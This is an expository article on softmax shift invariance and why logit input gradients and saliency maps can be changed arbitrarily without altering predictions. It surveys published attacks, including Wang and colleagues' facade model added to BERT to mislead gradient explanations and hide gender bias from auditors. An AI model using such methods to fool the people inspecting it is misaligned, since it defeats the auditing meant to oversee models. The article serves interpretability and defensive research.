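# Softmax shift invariance and the arbitrariness of logit input gradients

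## What are logits, softmax and input gradients?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Networks that choose among several classes usually compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and then apply a formula called softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities. To find out which parts of an input led to a prediction, researchers often measure how a logit changes when a pixel or a word changes slightly. However, softmax gives the same probabilities for many different sets of logits, so a measurement on one logit may not describe the prediction.

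### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Let x be the input, written as a list of D numbers. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has D = 784. A network with C classes maps x to C logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, each of which can be any real number. Softmax takes the exponential of every logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which makes the results add up to one:

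$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x)}$$

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and its logits for some photograph are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cat's probability depends on all three logits, so if the dog's logit were 4 and the others were unchanged, the cat's probability would fall to 0.12. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The cat's logit is 1 higher than the dog's, so the cat is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable.

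Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high probability to the correct class of each labelled example. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for an example of class i is $\ell_i(x) = -\log p_i(x)$. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.41; if it shows a fox, the loss is 2.41. Programming libraries offer loss functions that accept logits directly, but these apply softmax internally (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). The loss therefore depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

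### Input gradients and saliency maps

An input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one model output with respect to the D input coordinates. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that coordinate increases and the others stay fixed.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear class score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, and a weight of large magnitude marks an influential pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the input gradient at that image.

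Their saliency map is a picture of those weights. A single backward pass through the network, the computation that also supplies gradients during training, gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. The map shows the absolute value at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels for a colour image. The network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs, with labels for the images but no information about where the objects were. Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with an error of 46.4% in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a method may make five guesses per image. The winner, which was not restricted to training without object locations, had an error of 29.9%. A colour-segmentation step that turned the maps into regions contributed to the 46.4% result, so it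 does not measure the gradients alone, but it would be hard to explain if the maps were noise.

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability, though the reason they gave concerned another technique in the same paper, the synthesis of images that maximise a class score. Earlier, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had defined the explanation of a two-class prediction as the input gradient of the probability. With more classes, it used the gradient of the probability that the predicted class is wrong. In one of its examples, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, by petal and sepal size. Although the classifier puts the two related species in one class, the explanation for *setosa* flowers is that their petals are smaller than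 those of *versicolor*, and for *virginica* that they are larger.

The logit gradient is the input gradient of one logit, $\nabla f_i(x)$. The log-probability gradient is the input gradient of $\log p_i(x)$, and it equals the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class i. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, also distinguish logit gradients from loss gradients, and they observe that much interpretability work computes its maps from single logits.

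### Attribution methods

A saliency map is an example of an attribution, a set of scores meant to measure how much each input feature contributed to a chosen output. Several other attribution methods build on the gradient or resemble it, and each requires the user to choose the output.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its input coordinate. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), traces the method to a proposal for sharper maps. The paper illustrates the plain gradient with a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, however much is invested. With 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, which is what each investment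 adds to the total. The formula is written for a generic output neuron, so it applies to either a logit or a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret cite the paper as a case where researchers measure output changes on the logits, so the logit is the more likely target there.

**Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient over a path instead of reading it at one point. The user chooses a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. For an output F, the attribution to coordinate d is

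$$(x_d - x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_d}\, d\alpha$$

Their motivating example has one input x and the output 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if the input had no influence. The average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

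Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1. In a translation experiment, they attribute the probability of each German output token to the English input ("und" is attributed mostly to "and"). So the usual target is a probability. Lerma and Lucas argue that the method has to use probabilities, but the formula and the completeness property also hold for a logit, so their claim is about which uses are sound.

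**Grad-CAM** differentiates with respect to an internal layer of an image network instead of the pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer. Its feature maps are coarse grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. They average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per feature map, add up the maps with these weights, and keep only the positive part of the sum. The result is a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks common at the time. They specify the score "before the softmax", which is the logit, although Lerma and Lucas report implementations that use the probability.

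**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the value of an output neuron and distributes it backwards through the network. At each step it splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output value, apart from what bias terms absorb. Although Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) stress in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the procedure needs no derivatives, Ancona and colleagues prove that one common version gives exactly the same map as gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearity is the rectifier, max(0, z).

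Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) usually starts from the logit. Bach and colleagues left out the softmax layer when they first applied LRP to a digit classifier, and the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) includes the value before softmax in its definition of the method. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) instead starts from the gradient of the softmax probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a study of Grad-CAM and related methods, still describes the choice between scores before and after softmax as one that "remains debated".

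### Which models have a shared part in their logits

A softmax classifier computes C logits, but only C − 1 of its C probabilities can vary freely because they sum to one. The logits therefore have one extra degree of freedom at every input. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. This property is called shift invariance. The number can be any function of the input, and this report calls it the shared function, g(x).

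A classifier that answers a single yes-or-no question can do without softmax. It computes one logit f(x) and passes it through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Solving for f gives

$$f(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)}$$

which is the log-odds of a yes. The probability determines the logit completely, and there is no room for a shared function. The same holds for a network that tags a photograph with any number of labels and has a separate sigmoid for each, since its probabilities need not sum to one and each of them fixes its own logit. A softmax also loses its freedom if the designer holds one logit at zero for every input.

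Two-class problems can go either way. A network that distinguishes two types of tumour may have one sigmoid output or a softmax over two logits, and its predictions do not reveal which. With softmax, the probability of class 1 is the sigmoid of $f_1 - f_2$, so logits of 3 and 1 give the same 0.88 as a single logit of 2. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which trains networks for this kind of tumour typing, writes out the gradient:

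$$\nabla p_1 = p_1 (1 - p_1)\,(\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2)$$

Replacing the bracket in this formula with the gradient of the single logit gives the corresponding formula for the sigmoid. The difference $f_1 - f_2$ is the log-odds, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ individually have no counterpart in the one-output network.

Bach and colleagues formulate LRP for a score whose positive values indicate that the object is present, whose negative values indicate that it is absent, and whose zero marks the greatest uncertainty. The logit of a sigmoid fits this description because a logit of 0 gives a probability of one half. A softmax logit does not fit it, because the probability also depends on the other logits. The fox in the example above has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.09, but if the logits of cat and dog were both −5, the fox's probability would be 0.99 with the same logit.

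Language models are also softmax classifiers. To predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, a model computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary and applies softmax to them all. C is then the size of the vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more, and the spare degree of freedom exists at every position in the text. Because tokens are discrete, researchers take input gradients with respect to the embedding vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, use an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text.

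Adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a softmax classifier does not change its predicted probabilities at any input, but it adds ∇g(x) to the input gradient of every logit. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have entirely different logit saliency maps, so it is unclear what either map explains.

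## How can the gradients of the logits change while the predictions stay the same?

The shared function g can be as simple as the brightness of the top-left pixel or as complicated as a second neural network, provided that it has a gradient. Write the logits after the addition as

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } i$$

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds ∇g(x) to each logit's input gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients unchanged.

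### The proof

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so every term in softmax picks up the same factor, exp g(x), and the factor cancels:

$$\tilde p_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big(f_i(x) + g(x)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(f_j(x) + g(x)\big)} = \frac{\exp g(x)\,\exp f_i(x)}{\exp g(x)\,\sum_j \exp f_j(x)} = p_i(x)$$

The factor comes out of the sum in the denominator because g has the same value for every class. That value can differ between inputs because softmax handles each input separately.

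The loss for class i is −log p_i, so it cannot change either. This already settles the loss gradients, because two functions with the same value at every input also have the same slopes at every input. Writing the gradient out is still useful, since it shows where ∇g goes. From the definition of softmax,

$$\ell_i(x) = -f_i(x) + \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x), \qquad \nabla \ell_i(x) = -\nabla f_i(x) + \sum_j p_j(x)\, \nabla f_j(x)$$

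Replacing the old logits with the new ones adds $-\nabla g$ to the first term of the gradient and $\sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to the second. The sum equals $\nabla g$ because the probabilities add up to one, so the two additions cancel. The gradient of a single logit has no second term, so the added $\nabla g$ remains: $\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

The gradient of a probability behaves like the loss gradient. Lerma and Lucas write it as a weighted sum of all the logit gradients:

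$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big[(1 - p_c)\,\nabla f_c - \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, \nabla f_i\Big]$$

The weights in the bracket add up to zero, so any component shared by all the logit gradients cancels. If a feature has the same derivative K in every logit, a small change in it has no effect on any probability, yet a logit saliency map shows K, which can be any size. Lerma and Lucas point out that with two such features, one training run could give logit maps that rank the first far above the second, and another run could give the reverse, although neither feature affects the predictions at that input.

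Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) made a special case of this argument some years earlier in *Not Just a Black Box*, which described DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares a network's activations with its activations on a reference input. They noticed that a neuron which feeds every logit with the same weight contributes nothing to the softmax output. They therefore subtracted from each of the neuron's weights the average of its weights to all the classes, which leaves the softmax output unchanged and gives the neuron a score of zero. When the last layer computes weighted sums, as it does in most classifiers, the subtraction amounts to replacing each logit with the centred logit, apart from a constant. Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with one neuron and a fixed weight, whereas the later proof allows any function of the input.

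The proof does not depend on the data, so the two classifiers agree on the training set, on new test data and on inputs that resemble neither. No experiment that uses only their predictions can distinguish them. In a poster about the paper, Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that saliency maps can be arbitrary even for a model that generalises perfectly.

### An example with three classes

A classifier whose input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, might have the logits 2x₁ for cat, x₂ for dog and 0 for fox. At x = (1, 1) these are 2, 1 and 0, the same as for the photograph in the earlier example, so the cat's probability is again 0.665. The gradient of the cat's logit is (2, 0), so its saliency map puts all the importance on x₁.

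Suppose we now add g(x) = 5x₂ − 2x₁ to all three logits. They become 5x₂ for cat, 6x₂ − 2x₁ for dog and 5x₂ − 2x₁ for fox. At (1, 1) these are 5, 4 and 3. Each is 3 higher than before, so the probabilities are the same. But the gradient of the cat's logit is now (0, 5), so the saliency map assigns all the importance to x₂.

| At x = (1, 1) | Original | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
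| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Gradient of the cat's logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the dog's logit | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| Gradient of the fox's logit | (0, 0) | (−2, 5) |
| Gradient of the cat's log-probability | (0.67, −0.24) | (0.67, −0.24) |
| Gradient of the cat's centred logit | (1.33, −0.33) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| Gradient of the cat-minus-dog logit difference | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

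The last three rows each subtract something from the gradient of the cat's logit. The log-probability row subtracts the average of the three logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. In the original classifier this average is 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (0, 0) = (1.33, 0.24), and subtracting it from (2, 0) leaves (0.67, −0.24). In the altered classifier the average is (−0.67, 5.24), and subtracting it from (0, 5) leaves (0.67, −0.24) again. The centred logit row subtracts the unweighted average, which is (0.67, 0.33) before the alteration and (−1.33, 5.33) after it. The logit difference row subtracts the gradient of the dog's logit. In each case the added (−2, 5) appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels.

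All three of these gradients have a positive entry for x₁ and a negative one for x₂. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 in the altered classifier confirms the negative sign. The cat's logit rises from 5 to 5.5, but the dog's rises from 4 to 4.6 and the fox's from 3 to 3.5, so the cat's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.649. The altered logit map therefore shows a strong positive influence for a feature that makes the cat less likely. The original map doesn't show this fall either, because its entry for x₂ is zero. In the original classifier, x₂ affects the cat's probability through the dog's logit.

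Other attribution methods have the same problem when they start from the logit. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives (2, 0) for the original classifier and (0, 5) for the altered one. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same values. Completeness holds in both cases, since the cat's logit rises by 2 along the path in the original classifier and by 5 in the altered one. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, changes nothing here because ∇g is the same everywhere.

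The logits at a given input can also stay the same while their gradients change. If g is instead 5x₂ − 2x₁ − 3, it equals zero at (1, 1), so the logits there are still 2, 1 and 0, but their gradients are those in the right-hand column of the table.

### What "arbitrary" means

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". Softmax shift invariance lets the logit gradients change greatly while the predictions stay the same, but only within definite limits.

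For one chosen class c, the freedom is complete. Let h be any differentiable function of the input and set g = h − f_c. Then

$$\tilde f_c(x) = h(x), \qquad \tilde f_i(x) = h(x) + f_i(x) - f_c(x) \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

The logit of class c now equals h. In the example, the chosen class was cat and h was 5x₂, which gives g = 5x₂ − 2x₁. In an image classifier, h could be a network that responds only to the border of the picture, and the predictions would still match those of the original classifier.

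Choosing h also fixes the logit gradients of the other classes. The logit differences depend only on the probabilities, so the difference between any two logit gradients stays the same. For a digit classifier with 10 classes and 784 pixels, the ten logit gradients at one image contain 7,840 numbers. The predictions fix nine differences between gradients, or 7,056 numbers, and leave 784 free. The digit 3 can therefore have a map that highlights the left half while the digit 8 has one that highlights the right half only if the predictions already imply the difference between those two maps. If ∇g is much larger than the original gradients, all ten maps look nearly alike, as the gradients (0, 5), (−2, 6) and (−2, 5) do in the example.

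The other limit is that the added vectors at different inputs must together form a gradient field, because they are all gradients of one function. For example, in two dimensions, no function has the gradient (−x₂, x₁) at every point (x₁, x₂). These vectors point anticlockwise, so the function would have to rise all the way around a circle centred on the origin and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

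This second limit gives little protection to someone who inspects saliency maps, because a test set contains finitely many images. Each image has a small region around it that contains no other image, so a smooth function can have any slope at each image, regardless of its slope at the others. For any list of distinct images and any list of target pictures, some function g therefore turns the logit gradient at each image into the corresponding picture, and the chosen class can differ from image to image. Since people usually look at the map for the predicted class, g can make every map they look at arbitrary, even though it cannot set the maps of two classes independently at any one image.

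The argument so far is about which functions exist. The existing layers of a fixed-size network may be unable to compute a particular g, so adding g usually means attaching an extra branch. That branch could need to be large if g has to fit thousands of target pictures.

The proof shows that a network's predictions do not determine its logit gradients. Something else about the network might determine them, so the proof does not imply that the logit gradients of an ordinary trained network are noise. A logit may also have its own meaning as a log-density over inputs, in which case adding g changes that density.

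### Moving the heat maps of VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried the idea on VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last pooling layer of this network has 512 feature maps, or channels, of 7 by 7 activations each. They took the activation at the top-left position of every channel, added up all 512 of them, multiplied the total by K = 10 and added the result, t, to every logit:

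$$t = K \sum_k A_{00k}, \qquad \tilde f_i = f_i + t$$

Here $A_{00k}$ is the activation at position (0, 0) of channel k. The number t varies with the photograph but is the same for every class, so it is a shared function.

They then computed Grad-CAM heat maps for the original and altered networks, starting once from the logit and once from the probability. In a photograph with a soccer ball, the altered network's logit map highlighted the top-left corner instead of the ball, while its probability map matched the original network's. For the class "maze" in the same photograph, the altered logit map still highlighted the corner, while the other maps highlighted the lines on the grass. The altered logit map also highlighted the corner in a photograph of a dog. A large shared function would be expected to make the map nearly independent of the class, because it adds the same gradient to every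 logit.

The position of the highlight is harder to explain. In its original definition, Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions before weighting the channels. The gradient of t is 10 at the corner and 0 at the other 48 positions, so its average is about 0.2 for every channel. The altered map should therefore gain about 0.2 times the activations summed over channels at each position, and light up wherever the layer is most active, which need not be the corner. The published maps may come from an implementation that multiplies the gradient and activation at each position without averaging, which would put the whole addition in the corner. Either way, the altered logit map reflects t, which has no influence on the predictions.

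Lerma and Lucas call the demonstration a proof of concept, and it consists of a few pictures with no measurements across a dataset. The most important part of the claim, that the probabilities and probability maps stay the same, is proved mathematically for every possible image. The small number of examples only limits what one can conclude about how the altered logit maps look in general.

Further training on the loss does not remove t. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss E would change if each number inside the network changed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. For t the answer is zero:

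$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial t} = \sum_i \frac{\partial E}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial t} = 0$$

No probability depends on t, so no error signal flows back through the added connection, and the other weights get the same updates as they would without it. If both versions of VGG19 started from the same weights and were trained the same way, they would end up with the same trained weights, though one would still include t. This calculation covers only the loss. Weight decay, a separate penalty on large weights, could shrink K if K were trainable.

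Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a public model repository could swap in an altered network to undermine confidence in the model. A user who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong, though someone who inspected the architecture would be more likely to notice the change. Subtracting the mean logit before computing the gradients would cancel its effect. They also distinguish their result from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on the horse photographs. A heat map that highlights the watermark is then correct, because the network does rely on it. The highlighted corner in the altered VGG19 maps is not evidence that the network's predictions rely on that corner.

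### The same idea in an earlier attack

Before either of these papers, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, added the same number to every class score of a network, VGG-16, though they did not use the shift invariance of softmax. They wanted to make Grad-CAM show a picture of their choice. They attached an extra channel to the last convolutional layer and filled it with the target picture, which a small, randomly initialised network computed from the input photograph. Then they summed the channel's entries, multiplied the sum by 10,000, kept only the part after the decimal point, multiplied that by 0.01 and added the result to every class score.

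The resulting number is always below 0.01, but its slope with respect to each entry of the new channel is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Grad-CAM therefore gives the new channel a very large weight, and the target picture dominates the map. The method avoids the averaging problem in the VGG19 demonstration because the channel already contains the picture, and Grad-CAM only has to weight it.

Viering and colleagues kept the number small so that the scores would barely move. Its size doesn't affect the probabilities, because the number is the same for every class and softmax cancels it. They measured the effect on the whole ImageNet validation set, a much broader test than the three VGG19 examples. Accuracy was 71.592% before and after the change, and the heat maps came close to the intended pictures.

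They also built a version in which the extra network responds only to a small smiley sticker. On ordinary photographs the extra channel is blank and the heat maps match the original network's. When stickers are present, the map highlights them, although they do not affect the prediction. Accuracy on the photographs with stickers was 69.048% for both the original and the altered network. So a shared function can leave the heat maps unchanged on every image that an inspector is likely to try.

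In theory, two other constructions in the same paper leave the scores unchanged. In practice, the scores moved by up to 0.017 and the accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, which the paper traces to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. A shared function would cause the same problem in a real network if it were large enough for rounding to erase the differences between logits.

### Attacks that train the network

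Other researchers have changed explanations by training, and their attacks usually change the predictions a little. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took three trained image classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the heat maps. In one version, the penalty was smallest when the heat map highlighted the border of the photograph, whatever the photograph contained.

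On 10,000 validation images that were not part of the training, fine-tuning against Grad-CAM moved the map to the frame in 89.2% of cases for VGG19, 97.3% for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121, by the threshold that Heo and colleagues set for success. Across all their attacks, top-1 accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. To test whether the fooled network relied on different regions, they corrupted image regions in order of importance. Following the original map's order damaged the fooled DenseNet121 about as much as the original network, while following the fooled map's order did less damage than a random order. This suggests that the network still relied on roughly the same regions and that the new map misidentified them.

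Srinivas and Fleuret present shift invariance as the analytical explanation for Heo and colleagues' experimental results. It probably explains part of them, because fine-tuning can change the shared part of the logits without changing the classification loss. But accuracy fell, so the fine-tuning must also have changed the differences between logits, and nobody measured how much each change contributed to the new heat maps. Heo and colleagues' own explanation is that two networks can classify the same test data almost equally well but have decision boundaries of different shapes, and so different gradients.

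One of their attacks aims for a change that adding the same function to every logit could not produce in input gradients. They fine-tuned networks on images containing both an elephant and a fire engine to make each class's heat map look like the other's original map. Fine-tuning against layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on about 95% of the test images for VGG19, but almost no attempt worked for DenseNet121. The predictions determine the difference between two logits' input gradients, and swapping the gradients would reverse the sign of that difference. An exact swap would therefore change the predictions unless the two gradients were already equal. This argument does not apply directly to their heat maps, which come from an internal layer that the fine-tuning also changes.

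Fooling an attribution method reduces accuracy much more when the method averages over several inputs. Heo and colleagues lost about 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy when they fooled SmoothGrad to a visually satisfactory degree. Adding the same function with a constant gradient to every logit, as in the three-class example, would change SmoothGrad's result without any loss of accuracy, provided that SmoothGrad started from a logit.

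Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, came closer to adding a shared function, and their work is a useful test of where shift invariance applies. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then they trained a smaller network, which they call a facade, and added its outputs to BERT's. One term in the facade's training objective rewarded concentrating the gradient on useless words, either the first word of the text or common words such as "the" and "of". The other rewarded high-entropy outputs, meaning nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so that the facade would not interfere with the predictions.

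The facade's outputs must have differed between classes, at least near the sentences Wang and colleagues tested. Their attribution for a word multiplies the gradient of the loss by the vector that represents the word. If the facade had given all classes exactly equal outputs at and around every input, it would have been a shared function. The proof shows that a shared function leaves the loss gradient unchanged, so the attack would have failed. Instead, the attack raised the share of sentences in which the first word of the review had the highest attribution from 8.3% to 99.5%. The differences between classes must have been small enough to leave most predictions unchanged but steep enough to dominate the gradient.

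The paper does not directly measure how nearly equal the facade's outputs were. On film reviews, which have two classes, the first-word facade alone was 48.5% accurate and the common-word facade 56.9%. On a three-class task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they were 32.9% and 34.3% accurate. These accuracies are close to guessing, but a network that made confident, random predictions would score the same, so they do not establish that the outputs were nearly equal. The merged model's predictions are better evidence, since they matched the original model's on 99% of the film reviews and 98% of the sentence pairs. On a question-answering task, the common-word facade lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

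The facade had little effect on Integrated Gradients, which gave the first word the highest attribution in 2.2% of the reviews before the attack and 2.8% after it. Wang and colleagues explain that the method is designed to give equal attributions to models with equal predictions, and that the merged model was close enough to the original. This explanation holds when the method attributes the prediction or the loss, but not when it attributes a logit, as the change from (2, 0) to (0, 5) in the three-class example illustrates. The facade had more effect when they first fine-tuned BERT to have small gradients of its own, after which the first word had the highest attribution in 47.8% of the reviews.

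They considered a developer who wants to hide a model's bias from outside auditors. In one test, they trained a classifier on data with a strong gender imbalance to label biographies as those of surgeons or physicians. Merging the classifier with a facade model reduced the average attribution to words such as "he" and "her" from 0.017 to 0.006. Their method would work just as well with a facade that has a single output, added to the logit of every class. Such a facade would leave all predictions unchanged and could conceal the bias in any map computed from a logit, though not in the loss gradients that they examined.

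Most earlier work on misleading explanations altered the input rather than the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, still describes mainly this kind of attack, in which a barely visible change to an image transforms the attribution map but nearly preserves the prediction. It also describes models trained to give misleading results when attribution methods probe them with unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues consider input attacks unrealistic for an audit, where the developer controls the model and the auditor chooses its inputs.

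They suggest fine-tuning the suspect model or distilling it, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs, as possible defences. They add that either step changes the model, so an auditor could not tell whether a new explanation had exposed a manipulation or merely described a different model. Fine-tuning on the loss alone cannot correct a shared function g, for the same reason as with t in VGG19. Distilling from the probabilities removes g, since the probabilities do not depend on it, but the new model has its own shared part, which the probabilities also do not determine.

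## What do the logits say beyond the predicted probabilities?

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit doesn't change the predictions, so the shared part of the logits can carry other information. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) proposes using it to describe how common an input is. Each logit then combines the probability of a class given the input with the probability density of the input, and adding g changes only the density. This gives logit gradients a definite meaning, but the density may be unrelated to the real data unless someone trains the network to match it.

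### Energy-based models

A classifier's probabilities compare classes for a single input, whereas a probability density compares different inputs. A density over images of handwritten digits, for example, would be high for images that look like digits and extremely low for random noise. A density cannot be negative, and its integral over all possible inputs must equal one. The second condition is hard for a neural network to satisfy because it depends on the network's outputs at every possible input.

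An energy-based model avoids the problem by letting the network output any real number. This number is the energy E(x), which is low for common inputs and high for rare ones. The density is

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x'))\, dx'$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the normalising constant Z makes the total equal one. If x is a single number and E(x) = x²/2, then Z is √(2π), or about 2.51, and the density is a bell curve. The idea comes from statistical physics, though Cheng and Courville (2023) warn in *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* that the energy in their model of particle collisions is abstract, not the physical energy of the particles.

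Nobody can compute Z exactly for images, because it depends on the energy of every possible image, and there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels per pixel. Comparing inputs does not require Z, because Z is the same for every x. The ratio of the density of input a to that of input b is exp(E(b) − E(a)), and the input gradient of log p(x) is −∇E(x).

### Logits as log-densities

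Grathwohl and colleagues read the logit of class i as the logarithm of a joint density, up to a constant:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z}$$

The joint density is high when the input x often occurs together with the label i. Adding it up over the classes gives the density of the input alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x) - \log Z$$

The logarithm of the sum in the last formula is the LogSumExp of the logits, so the energy of an input is minus its LogSumExp. The exponential of the LogSumExp is the classifier's implicit density before division by Z. When we divide p(x, i) by p(x), Z cancels and we get the ordinary softmax probability of class i for the input x, so this interpretation is compatible with every prediction.

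Taking the logarithm of p(x, i) = p(x) p_i(x) gives an identity for the logit and, because Z is a constant, one for its gradient:

$$f_i(x) = \log p(x) + \log p_i(x) + \log Z, \qquad \nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p_i(x)$$

A logit gradient is therefore the sum of the density gradient ∇log p(x) and the log-probability gradient. Adding g to every logit adds exactly g to LogSumExp, so the density gradient changes by ∇g and the log-probability gradient stays the same. In the three-class example, the cat's logit gradient changes from (2, 0) to (0, 5) only because the density gradient changes from (1.33, 0.24) to (−0.67, 5.24).

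When the prediction is confident, the density gradient makes up almost all of the logit gradient. At (5, 1), the logits of the original classifier are 10, 1 and 0, and the cat's probability is 0.9998. The log-probability gradient is only about (0.0003, −0.0001), because a probability so close to one can hardly rise, but the logit gradient is still (2, 0). Image classifiers are often this confident, and their logit maps then show almost nothing except the density gradient.

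In Srinivas and Fleuret's result, the logit gradient is the gradient of log p(x | i), where p(x | i) is the density of inputs within class i. They assume that all classes are equally common, but the gradient does not need this assumption because the frequency of a class does not vary with x. Under this interpretation, a logit map for "cat" shows which pixel changes would make the picture more typical of cat pictures. The map could highlight fur even if the classifier only has to tell cats from dogs, where fur is little help.

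Srinivas and Fleuret apply the same interpretation to other techniques that use logits. Synthesising an image that maximises a class logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did, amounts to searching for a peak of p(x | i). In the pixel-perturbation test, a researcher deletes the pixels that a saliency map marks as unimportant and checks that the output barely changes. If the output is a logit, the change is the logarithm of p(x′ | i)/p(x | i), where x′ is the altered image. A map can then do well because the altered image has a similar implicit density, regardless of how the prediction changes. They recommend that researchers also measure the change in probability or accuracy.

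### Any density is compatible with any predictions

Let q(x) be any differentiable density that is positive everywhere, and choose

$$g(x) = \log q(x) - \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \tilde f_i(x) = \log q(x) + \log p_i(x)$$

The exponentials of the new logits sum to q(x) at every input, so the implicit density is q, with Z = 1. The predicted probabilities are unchanged.

In the three-class example, q could be a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the origin. Its log-gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), so the cat's logit gradient becomes (−0.33, −1.24), while the cat's probability is still 0.665. Similarly, a digit classifier could have the implicit density of handwritten digits, faces or smooth noise and make the same predictions. The construction works for any probabilities p_i, so a classifier can also be an excellent density model and make useless predictions.

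### Does an ordinary classifier contain a generative model?

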